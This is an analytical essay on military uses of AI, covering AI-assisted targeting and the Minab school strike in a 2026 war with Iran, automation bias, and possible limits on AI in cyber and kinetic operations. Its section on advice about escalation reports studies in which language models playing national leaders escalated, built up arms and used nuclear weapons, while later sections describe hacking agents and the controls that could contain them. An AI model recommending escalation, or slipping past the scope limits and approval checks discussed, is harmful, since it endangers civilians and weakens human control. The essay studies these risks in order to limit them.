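The first big test was the war with Iran. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reported that American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 by 5 March. Admiral Brad Cooper, who ran the campaign, called it nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. His spokesman, Timothy Hawkins, told Bloomberg that AI first screened incoming data so that human analysts could concentrate on verification.

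U.S. forces therefore used AI widely in choosing what to hit, but it is less clear how many targets the AI itself proposed. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 on the first day, but The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets. It may have sorted and ranked targets that people or other software had already proposed. AI's role is likely to grow either way, since Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that revised American targeting doctrine gives it a larger part.

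### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, at least one American missile hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. It was the deadliest reported strike of the war. The Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reports that teachers had just phoned parents and asked them to collect their children early because bombs were falling on Tehran. The research group Airwars has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 or more.

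The U.S. government has not accepted responsibility, and President Trump said in June, "I don't think it was us." But a preliminary Pentagon investigation found that the United States was at fault, according to reports that officials confirmed in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), relying on Bloomberg, says Hegseth's advisers told staff to hold back the full report until after the elections on 3 November. The Pentagon does not seem to have published it since, so most of what follows comes from unnamed officials.

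The main cause was apparently old data. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and the two still shared a compound, but the school had its own walls and entrances by about 2016. The New York Times reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency still identified the building to commanders as a military target. An analyst had noticed the change years earlier but recorded it in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

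People also removed or ignored safeguards. The Pentagon had cut its staff for preventing civilian harm by about 90%, and the team at the command in charge of the war had shrunk from ten people to one, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), which summarizes a Bloomberg investigation. Three sources told CNN that senior commanders, for "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026).

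Erfan's headline overstates AI's role. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg named overreliance on Maven as one of several causes. Some staff had reportedly expected Maven to point out old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not do so for the school. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites former officials and others who blamed people, and the Arms Control Association considers AI's role unclear.

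CNN's account is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's, because in one the targeting platform gave warnings and in the other the staff waited for warnings that never came. Both could be true if the platform warned that many files were old but no warning indicated that this particular building had become a school.

No public evidence shows that an AI picked the school, and people can make this mistake without AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. The CIA had mistaken the building for that of a Yugoslav military agency, and the databases did not show the embassy's new location. An intelligence officer had doubts about the building, but his warnings did not stop the strike.

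AI seems to have mattered at Minab in two less direct ways. It helped cut the time needed to prepare targets from hours to minutes, which made the pace of the campaign possible. Some staff also appear to have relied on Maven for a check it wasn't performing. If so, the software did harm without giving any bad advice, because people took the lack of a warning to mean the file was sound.

### Why people approve bad advice

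Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, has already killed people in war. In March 2003 an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the jet as an enemy missile, and the soldiers had very little time to decide. British investigators noted that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly and trust the system.

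Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn measured this tendency in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 people in nine countries. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. Some then received advice, labelled as coming from either a human analyst or an AI, and could change their answers. People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew a lot.

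This is encouraging because it suggests that good training could help, though a short introductory course might make officers worse at judging advice. But the participants were ordinary adults who knew that nobody would die. Professional reviewers have more training, but they are more tired and may face a commander who wants targets.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, published by Colin Holbrook and colleagues in 2024, reports a harsher test, in which a robot gave random advice. Participants saw a rapid series of images, each labeled as enemies or civilians. They then saw one image again without its label, identified it as one or the other, and chose whether to fire a missile. The robot gave its opinion before they made their final choice. When it disagreed with them, participants changed their minds well over half the time, and their accuracy fell from about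 70% to about 50%, no better than chance.

Many of these participants were students, and the images flashed past too quickly for anyone to be sure of them. Even so, the result suggests that a 50% miss rate is realistic when reviewers are hurried and uncertain. It also supports the concern experts raised before Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

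### When advice saves lives

Better advice could have prevented the Minab strike. According to Erfan, commercial satellite images from 2018 showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. Software that compared recent images with the targeting database could have detected the discrepancy and held the file until someone resolved it. Palantir has since added a function to Maven that rechecks the underlying intelligence for errors "that human review missed". An April 2026 Lawfare article argues that the military already has the tools to use AI responsibly and reduce civilian harm, and that its real problem is a badly flawed process for choosing targets.

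Advice doesn't have to be perfect to help. Pentagon data from 2024, cited by Air Force Times, put Maven's accuracy in identifying objects at about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts. Suppose each of them labels 1,000 objects, and treat every mistake as a wrongful nomination, which exaggerates the danger but keeps the sums simple:

- Analysts working alone make 160 mistakes.
- Maven working alone makes 400.
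- If analysts check Maven's labels and miss 16% of its mistakes, 64 remain.
- If they approve whatever Maven proposes, all 400 remain.

In this example, adding AI is an improvement only if reviewers miss fewer than 40% of its errors. The figures are old, and Maven has probably improved, which would favour AI in the comparison. But Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather, and reviewers may miss the same cases it gets wrong, because blurred images are hard for people too.

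Armies could also use the time AI saves to check targets. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that in an Army demonstration, 20 people using Maven did targeting work that had needed 2,000 in 2003. An army that kept 200 people on the job could give each target ten times as much human attention as a team of 20 and still free 1,800 people. But an army under pressure will be tempted to strike more targets instead, and both CNN's sources on Iran and RUSI's assessment of Gaza suggest that this happened.

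### Who has to check?

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify the target. A commander who approves a strike clearly decides upon it. Officers who assemble the target file and choose the munition are probably planning it, whatever their rank. An analyst who only answers a question about an old photograph probably isn't, though lawyers could disagree about the boundary. If Maven takes over part of a planner's work, the planner still has to make sure that someone verifies the target properly.

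In cases of doubt, the protocol also requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian and to presume that a school is not in military use. A score doesn't settle whether the remaining doubt is small enough. Human Rights Watch warns that protection "drifts downward" when states substitute probabilities for legal judgement. A reviewer who has 20 seconds and a summary can hardly have done everything feasible, unless there was truly no time for more.

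Hegseth is right that humans remain responsible, and this gives commanders a reason to be careful. But the law judges them on the information reasonably available at the time. A commander who relied in good faith on a convincing but false file may have broken no rule, so civilians can die without anyone being to blame. Just Security discusses the Minab strike as a case of this problem. If commanders bypassed warnings, as CNN reported, they would find it much harder to argue that they acted reasonably.

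And responsibility deters carelessness only if someone enforces it. After an American strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon admitted its mistake in less than a month. After more than nine months, it has not done the same over Minab.

Few rules deal specifically with advisory AI. A House committee wants the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning and target selection. One analyst said this would be a "big change", according to *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* in Air & Space Forces Magazine.

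The ICRC wants decision-support systems to assist human judgement without replacing or hindering it. It wants users to understand a system's limits, be able to question its output, and have enough time and other information to do so. A 2024 report it published with the Geneva Academy, a research centre on the law of war, also discusses restricting such systems to particular tasks and deliberately slowing some decisions. These measures go further than requiring a human in the loop, because they concern the share of errors the human can catch.

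### Advice on whether to escalate

Advice can do the most harm at the top of a government, where a single decision may start or widen a war. Researchers have put language models into simulated crises to study what they might recommend to leaders.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had a language model run eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Each country could choose among 27 actions, from negotiating to launching a nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in scenarios that began with peace, an invasion or a cyber attack. All five models tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly and without an obvious reason. They also built up arms and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training was the most violent.

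The study had no human players, so it could not show whether people would have done better. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared people with models in *Human vs. Machine* (2024). They put 214 national security experts through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then had language models play the same teams. The models agreed with the experts on many choices, but they could be more aggressive, and their behaviour varied with the model and the wording of the instructions. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. The simulated discussions were also strangely harmonious, which is a weakness in an adviser that may need to tell a leader that a plan is bad.

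In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the political scientist Kenneth Payne had three later models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play 21 games against one another as leaders of nuclear powers. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. No model surrendered or made a real concession. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but much more aggressive when it faced a deadline.

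These results are worrying, but it is easy to read too much into them. Twenty-one games is a small sample, and a model may treat a fictional nuclear crisis as a game to win. Companies have released several newer models, which might behave differently. Most importantly, the models in Payne's study played leaders rather than advising them. A real president has advisers besides the AI, more time than a targeting officer and a strong personal reason to avoid nuclear war.

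The studies show that a model's advice can change sharply with a deadline or a different instruction, and the official using it may not know this. White House policy, as DiNapoli quotes it, forbids agencies from using AI to remove the human in the loop from actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear weapons. But an aide who passed a model's recommendation to the president without questioning it could still count as the human in the loop.

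## Which limits would bound the harm better?

An AI that hacks or advises can contribute to deaths without firing a weapon. Confining military AI to non-kinetic operations still has strengths, and any alternative should be measured against them.

### What the kinetic line does well

The rule "the AI never fires" is easy to state and teach. A recruit can apply it without legal advice, whereas governments still disagree about what counts as an "attack".

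Confining military AI to non-kinetic operations also removes the fastest route from a software error to a death. If an armed drone mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, only seconds may pass before the explosion. A wrong command to a circuit breaker usually leaves more time, because hospitals have generators and a crew can drive to the substation to restore power. If the AI gives bad advice, an officer still has to accept it before it is acted on. These safeguards sometimes fail, but an autonomous missile may have no such safeguards.

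The rule could also be one of several safeguards, as existing limits on autonomous weapons are. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), armed forces generally use these weapons only against objects such as incoming missiles, radars and warships. They mostly keep the weapons away from civilians, and an operator can almost always intervene. If two independent safeguards each miss one dangerous error in five, only one in 25 gets past both. Armed forces used landmines, a crude kind of autonomous weapon, with far fewer restrictions, and the harm to civilians led governments to negotiate treaties against them.

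However, a rule confining military AI to non-kinetic operations would forbid some of its safer uses. Guns that defend a ship against missiles are kinetic, so AI could not run them even at sea with an operator watching. The same rule would let an AI agent choose its own way through a foreign computer network.

Compliance is also hard to check. An inspector can see a missile but not whether a pilot or software fires it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that a loitering munition, a drone that waits over an area before diving onto a target, may switch between strikes that a human authorises and strikes that the AI carries out. A software update could therefore break the rule without changing anything an inspector can see. The temptation to break it would be greatest when jamming cuts the pilot's link and the drone would otherwise be lost.

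### Five cases

The alternatives are easier to compare on specific operations, which resemble real ones:

- **Grid:** An AI opens a city's breakers for four hours to darken a military headquarters, and a hospital loses power too.
- **Malware:** A program enters through one company's software, spreads by itself and erases every computer it reaches.
- **Water:** An AI shuts down the controls of a town's water plant, which serves no military base.
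- **Agent:** An AI agent sets out to disable an air-defence computer and chooses its own route there.
- **Recommendations:** Software proposes thousands of bombing targets a day for officers to approve.

The kinetic line permits all five, at least in the broad version that looks only at the AI's own means.

### Limits on the target

The best-known limit on targets in cyberspace is a UN norm from 2015. Experts from 20 governments, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed that states should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that breaches international law and intentionally damages critical infrastructure or impairs its service to the public. UN members reaffirmed the norm in 2021.

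The norm has a poor record. The General Assembly called on states to follow the experts' report on 23 December 2015, the day hackers blacked out parts of western Ukraine. Since then, hackers have attacked a Ukrainian city's heating, Polish energy sites and American water utilities, and investigators suspect states in all three cases. The norm may have prevented some harm, since nobody knows how many operations governments cancelled because of it, but it hasn't prevented the most serious known attacks.

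The norm is voluntary, covers only intentional damage, and lets each state decide which of its own infrastructure is critical. It also forbids only activity that already breaches international law. In wartime, a grid that supplies an army headquarters may be a lawful target, so the norm might not protect a hospital on the same grid.

A stricter rule would allow AI to act only against things that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) recommends this for autonomous weapons. It gives the example of a bus carrying soldiers, which can be a lawful target but may be back in civilian service by the time the weapon strikes. A warship would still be military. In cyber operations, the rule would protect civilian power grids and water plants even in wartime, while leaving air-defence computers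 as possible targets.

Governments have been reluctant to accept this limit. Negotiators included a similar restriction in earlier drafts on autonomous weapons but had removed it by August 2026. An army that wants to cut power to a headquarters will consider the grid too useful a target to give up.

Outsiders can check fairly easily whether a target limit is being followed, because a utility knows when its pumps stop, but proving who stopped them is harder. CADE's *OEWG 2021-2025 adopts its Final Report* describes the UN's permanent forum on cyber security, which discusses such norms but does not judge violations. The forum's first full meeting ended on 24 July 2026, two days before the attacks on Minnesota's water systems began. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* summarises the meeting, where governments complained that states use proxies so they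 can deny involvement.

### Limits on the expected effect

A limit could be based on an operation's expected harm to civilians rather than on what it hits. Planners would estimate how many civilians would lose power, water or medical care, for how long, and how many might die as a result. The rule would forbid any operation whose expected harm exceeded a fixed ceiling.

One possible unit is the customer-hour, or one customer without a service for one hour. The 2015 blackout in Ukraine caused at most 1.35 million customer-hours of lost power, since about 225,000 customers were cut off for up to six hours. A ceiling of 10,000 would have prohibited an attack of that size, but would still let a force cut power to a base and almost 1,000 nearby homes for ten hours. A hospital counts as just one customer, so the rule would also need a list of services that AI may not interrupt at all.

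Unlike the limit that proportionality sets, the ceiling stays where it is however much the commander wants the target.

The obvious objection is that planners can't predict effects well enough. They may not know that a hospital's generator is broken, or which companies share a network. AI makes effects even harder to predict, because, as Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn, a system can fail badly in new conditions, even if the difference would seem irrelevant to a person.

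Planners could still apply the rule without an exact forecast by assuming the worst about whatever they don't know. For example, they could count everyone on the power line as affected and treat every backup generator as broken. If they couldn't establish a credible maximum for the harm, they would have to cancel the operation. The draft that the ICRC supported in August similarly prohibited autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. Drawing the line at kinetic operations also depends on a prediction, that operations without weapons will usually do little harm. That single prediction covers thousands of different operations and is made without examining any of them.

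This caution would rule out some cyber operations that would have been harmless, and a commander might order an air strike instead. The same ceiling should therefore apply to the air strike.

Military lawyers and inspectors could check forecasts against what happened. If an AI was supposed to interrupt power for an hour but the power stayed off for a week, someone should explain why. Planners could evade the rule by making optimistic forecasts. They could also split one large operation into several small ones, so the ceiling should cover a whole campaign as well as each operation.

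### Limits to what someone can undo

A reversibility rule would favour opening a breaker over burning out a transformer, and encrypting files and keeping the key over erasing them. Planners would have to test the method for undoing the damage as carefully as the attack itself, and keep control of that method. If an agent deleted itself inside a network its operators could not reach, it might leave nobody able to restore the system.

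The rule works well for machines but badly for people, because restoring the power doesn't bring back a patient who died during the outage. The rule would have to include a deadline, such as restoring power before hospitals run out of backup fuel, and even then it wouldn't help a hospital whose generator failed immediately.

Victims can verify whether their systems came back, but not whether the attacker intended to restore them. A force could also evade a rule that allows only reversible operations by repeating one. Cutting off a city's water for three hours every day may be reversible each time, but residents would not have a reliable supply.

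### Limits on scope

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the UN talks on autonomous weapons, lists four ways to restrict the scale of an operation: "types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements". It also says states should keep a weapon within a defined perimeter, make sure that people can deactivate it in time or that it disables itself, and prevent it from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention. Negotiators have since replaced this draft, but its limits are specific enough to try applying to code.

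A drone's operating area can be set as a box on a map. A network has no equivalent, because neighboring computers may have no connection, while two on different continents may share a password. NotPetya started in Ukraine and reached New Jersey through companies' internal networks. A rule limiting it to Ukraine would have had little effect unless the program could identify which computers were there.

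The Pentagon's cyber testing instruction divides networks into "blue space", which the United States and its partners protect, "red space", which an enemy owns or controls, and "gray space", which covers almost everything else. Confining an agent to red space is less precise than it sounds, because the agent may have to cross gray space to get there, and an enemy's files may sit in the same commercial data centre as a clinic's.

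A list of permitted machines would work better. The agent would check that a computer was on the list before changing anything on it, and would stop if it could not tell. Stuxnet's sabotage code worked roughly like this, by looking for particular equipment. Each permission should expire quickly because network addresses can pass from one customer to another.

Limits on number need care too. Stuxnet spread widely despite its limit of three computers per memory stick, partly because newly infected computers could infect more sticks. Suppose each copy of a program makes three more. After ten rounds there are

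1 + 3 + 3² + … + 3¹⁰ = 88,573 copies,

even though no single copy has broken its limit. If the program stops after three rounds, there are only 40. A limit therefore has to apply to the total number of copies or the number of rounds, not just to what each copy may do.

Ordinary software around the AI can enforce these limits better than the AI's instructions can. A neural network may misread an instruction, but a separate program can refuse to send any command to an unlisted machine. An agent good enough to break into a military network might still find a flaw in that program.

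If an enemy captures the code before it deletes itself, outside experts can often read its expiry date and target checks, as they did with Stuxnet. Commanders could also gradually loosen the limits by adding machines to the list or extending the expiry date. The ICRC already sees armed forces developing autonomous weapons for more types of targets and situations.

### Could the Geneva text cover hacking agents?

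On 4 September 2026 the UN group adopted a report that describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and technology "operating together" that can, without operator intervention, choose and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life". EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) argues that this description could cover more than negotiators intended. Earlier drafts required the parts to be "functionally integrated", which would probably have excluded a weather station that merely helps a missile battery. Under the new wording, any sensor or analysis program that can feed data to an autonomous weapon might count as part of it and might need a legal review.

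A target-recommendation system could therefore fit the description if it passed targets directly to an autonomous weapon, but probably wouldn't if an officer approved each target, however quickly.

It is less clear whether the description covers the hacking agent. In an automatic United Nations transcript of the final day, the chair explains that the description depends on what a system can do, not on what its makers designed it for. An agent that can cut a hospital's power can cause loss of life, but the description still requires a "weapon", and whether code counts as one is an old question that remains open.

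The text is not binding for now. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from the day before, shows the chair removing a paragraph that covered, among other things, the manufacture of such weapons. Some delegations thought "shall" sounded too much like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening existing duties. Austria regretted the removal. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) cites a campaign funder that named the United States, Russia, India and Israel as leading opponents of treaty negotiations. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the November conference produced no mandate to negotiate a binding ban, so any limit in the next few years will probably have to come from governments restricting their own forces.

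### Human decisions with a real chance to refuse

A rule on human decisions would require a named person to approve each strike or irreversible step, and would give that person enough time and information to say no. For target recommendations, this could mean at least ten minutes to review each file, a second source that the software didn't supply, and no penalty for refusing.

An army that can strike thousands of targets a day could probably staff a ten-minute review of each one. Maven can reportedly handle 5,000 targets a day, and reviewing them all would take about 833 hours, or 105 people working eight-hour shifts. Ten minutes might still be too short for a difficult file, but it is 30 times as long as the 20-second reviews that Israeli officers described.

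Supervisors could test the reviewers by adding files with known mistakes to the queue. If reviewers approved half of those files, the army would know reviewers were missing about half of such errors and could slow down before anyone died. Inspectors could also check how long each review took and how often reviewers refused. A refusal rate near zero would be a warning unless the software was extremely accurate.

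The same rule could make a hacking agent pause and ask its operators before entering a computer they had not approved. It couldn't ask from inside a network with no outside connection, so it would have to stop there or have very narrow permissions. This would make some missions impossible, but a limit sometimes has to do that.

Human approval helps much less when the approver wants to cause the harm. According to U.S. prosecutors, Russian officers deliberately caused the blackouts in Ukraine, so asking one of them to confirm the command would not have prevented the blackouts.

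Interpretation can also weaken the requirement. On the last day of the September talks, Turkey said that references to human judgement and control should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control", according to the United Nations transcript. That is reasonable for a missile defence system, which may have to fire within seconds, but a government could use the same words to justify giving a reviewer almost no time to assess a target that was not about to move.

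### Testing and legal review

Before using a system, a military could test how it fails and have lawyers decide where its use would be lawful. Testers could release self-spreading malware in a sealed network and see whether it stopped spreading. They could measure targeting software's error rate on past cases where the correct answer is known, including schools and clinics that were once military buildings.

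Such tests are useful only to the extent that they resemble the real target. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a weapon that engineers train on many environments but test only in temperate Europe. As they adjust it to pass the European tests, it may get worse in the tropics, and nobody would notice until it was in use. The same problem arises if a hacking agent is tested on a practice network that is tidier than a real water company's.

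Testing also has to continue after approval. The Pentagon's instruction requires developers to report changes to a cyber weapon, including changes in the target environment. It leaves the rules for retesting to officials in each service or agency. An AI agent might need a new test whenever its model, tools or target changed, and officials under pressure will be tempted to classify large changes as small to avoid retesting.

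Governments can also enforce requirements through contracts. *The Tactical Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli and Afina, 2025) suggests that armed forces should demand safety and transparency when they buy AI, and use certification to hold developers to a common standard. But it acknowledges that such internal controls vary in strength between countries.

Testing does not limit harm by itself. It can show that an agent reaches the wrong computer once in 100 missions, but someone still has to decide whether that rate is acceptable. Testing works best as evidence for a limit on effect or scope.

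### How the limits compare

In the table, "yes" means a force honestly following the limit would have to cancel or substantially change the operation. "Partly" means the answer depends on details, and "no" means the operation could go ahead.

| Limit | Grid | Malware | Water | Agent | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No kinetic AI | No | No | No | No | No |
| UN infrastructure norm | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
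| Only objects that are military by nature | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Ceiling on expected effects | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Only reversible effects | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Limits on scope | No | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| Human decision with time to refuse | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Testing and legal review | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |

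The first row slightly understates what the kinetic line can prevent, because all five cases are non-kinetic. If the table included an autonomous armed drone, the kinetic line would be the only limit certain to stop it. The row for recommendations would also change if the rule counted a bombing carried out on the AI's advice.

Scope limits would not prevent the harm from the grid attack because the blackout is already narrow. It involves one engagement against one target in one city and lasts four hours, but the hospital still loses power. For the same reason, scope limits would not prevent an attack on a single water plant, though they would stop an attack on 30 plants at once.

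Limits on targets only partly prevent harm from the malware and the agent. A planner could choose a lawful military target for either, and the harm would come from the computers it reached along the way. The limits also only partly prevent harm from bad recommendations, because an outdated file can make a school look like a naval building.

That kind of mistake also defeats a ceiling on effects. If planners believe that a building holds only sailors, they may forecast no civilian deaths. A human reviewer with a recent photograph has a better chance of catching the error, which is why the entries in the last column depend so much on time and independent information.

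Human approval is only a partial limit on malware because an officer approves its release once and may have no later chance to stop it. Testing is a better limit because a program that spreads without limit in a sealed network should fail the test, even if nobody can predict which companies it would reach outside.

A good limit has to leave room for uses that protect people as well as bound harm, so counting the "yes" entries alone would be misleading. A ban on all military AI would get all five. Together, the ceiling on effects and a real human decision cover all five cases. Scope limits are a valuable backup because they can hold even when the forecast is wrong. A program that can make only 40 copies may still damage 40 important computers, but it can't spread as widely as NotPetya did.

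The kinetic line could remain alongside these limits as a simple rule for weapons, preferably with an exception for supervised missile defence. It works well for that purpose, but it would not be treated as evidence that other military uses of AI are safe.

### Can outsiders check secret operations?

Armed forces will not publish their cyber tools or target lists. A critic could therefore argue that outsiders would have to take limits on effects, scope and human decisions on trust, whereas they can photograph missiles.

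A ban on using AI in kinetic operations can also be broken in secret, because the forbidden part is software and a photograph of a missile doesn't show what fires it. Breaches of the other limits leave evidence. Utilities can record outages, security companies can analyze captured code, and researchers can estimate deaths. This evidence doesn't prove what a commander expected, but it can show that a promised limit failed.

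Inspectors and legislators with security clearances could read forecasts, test results and records of refused targets without making them public. The Pentagon's instruction already allows authorised outsiders to request its test records, and commanders must contribute to an annual internal report on cyber weapons they used under a waiver. Publishing the number of waivers each year would show whether exceptions were becoming routine and would reveal little to an enemy.

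Persi Paoli and Afina suggest that states with secret doctrine on military AI could release short unclassified summaries. A state could easily write a flattering summary, so figures checked by inspectors would be more useful. Two rival governments would still have little reason to believe each other's figures, and neither would let the other inspect its cyber weapons.

Some limits are worth adopting even without that trust. A government benefits from stopping its own malware from spreading whether or not it can verify its rival's behaviour, since NotPetya also infected Russia's state oil company. A government has less selfish reason to spare an enemy's water plant, and the secrecy objection remains strong for that limit.
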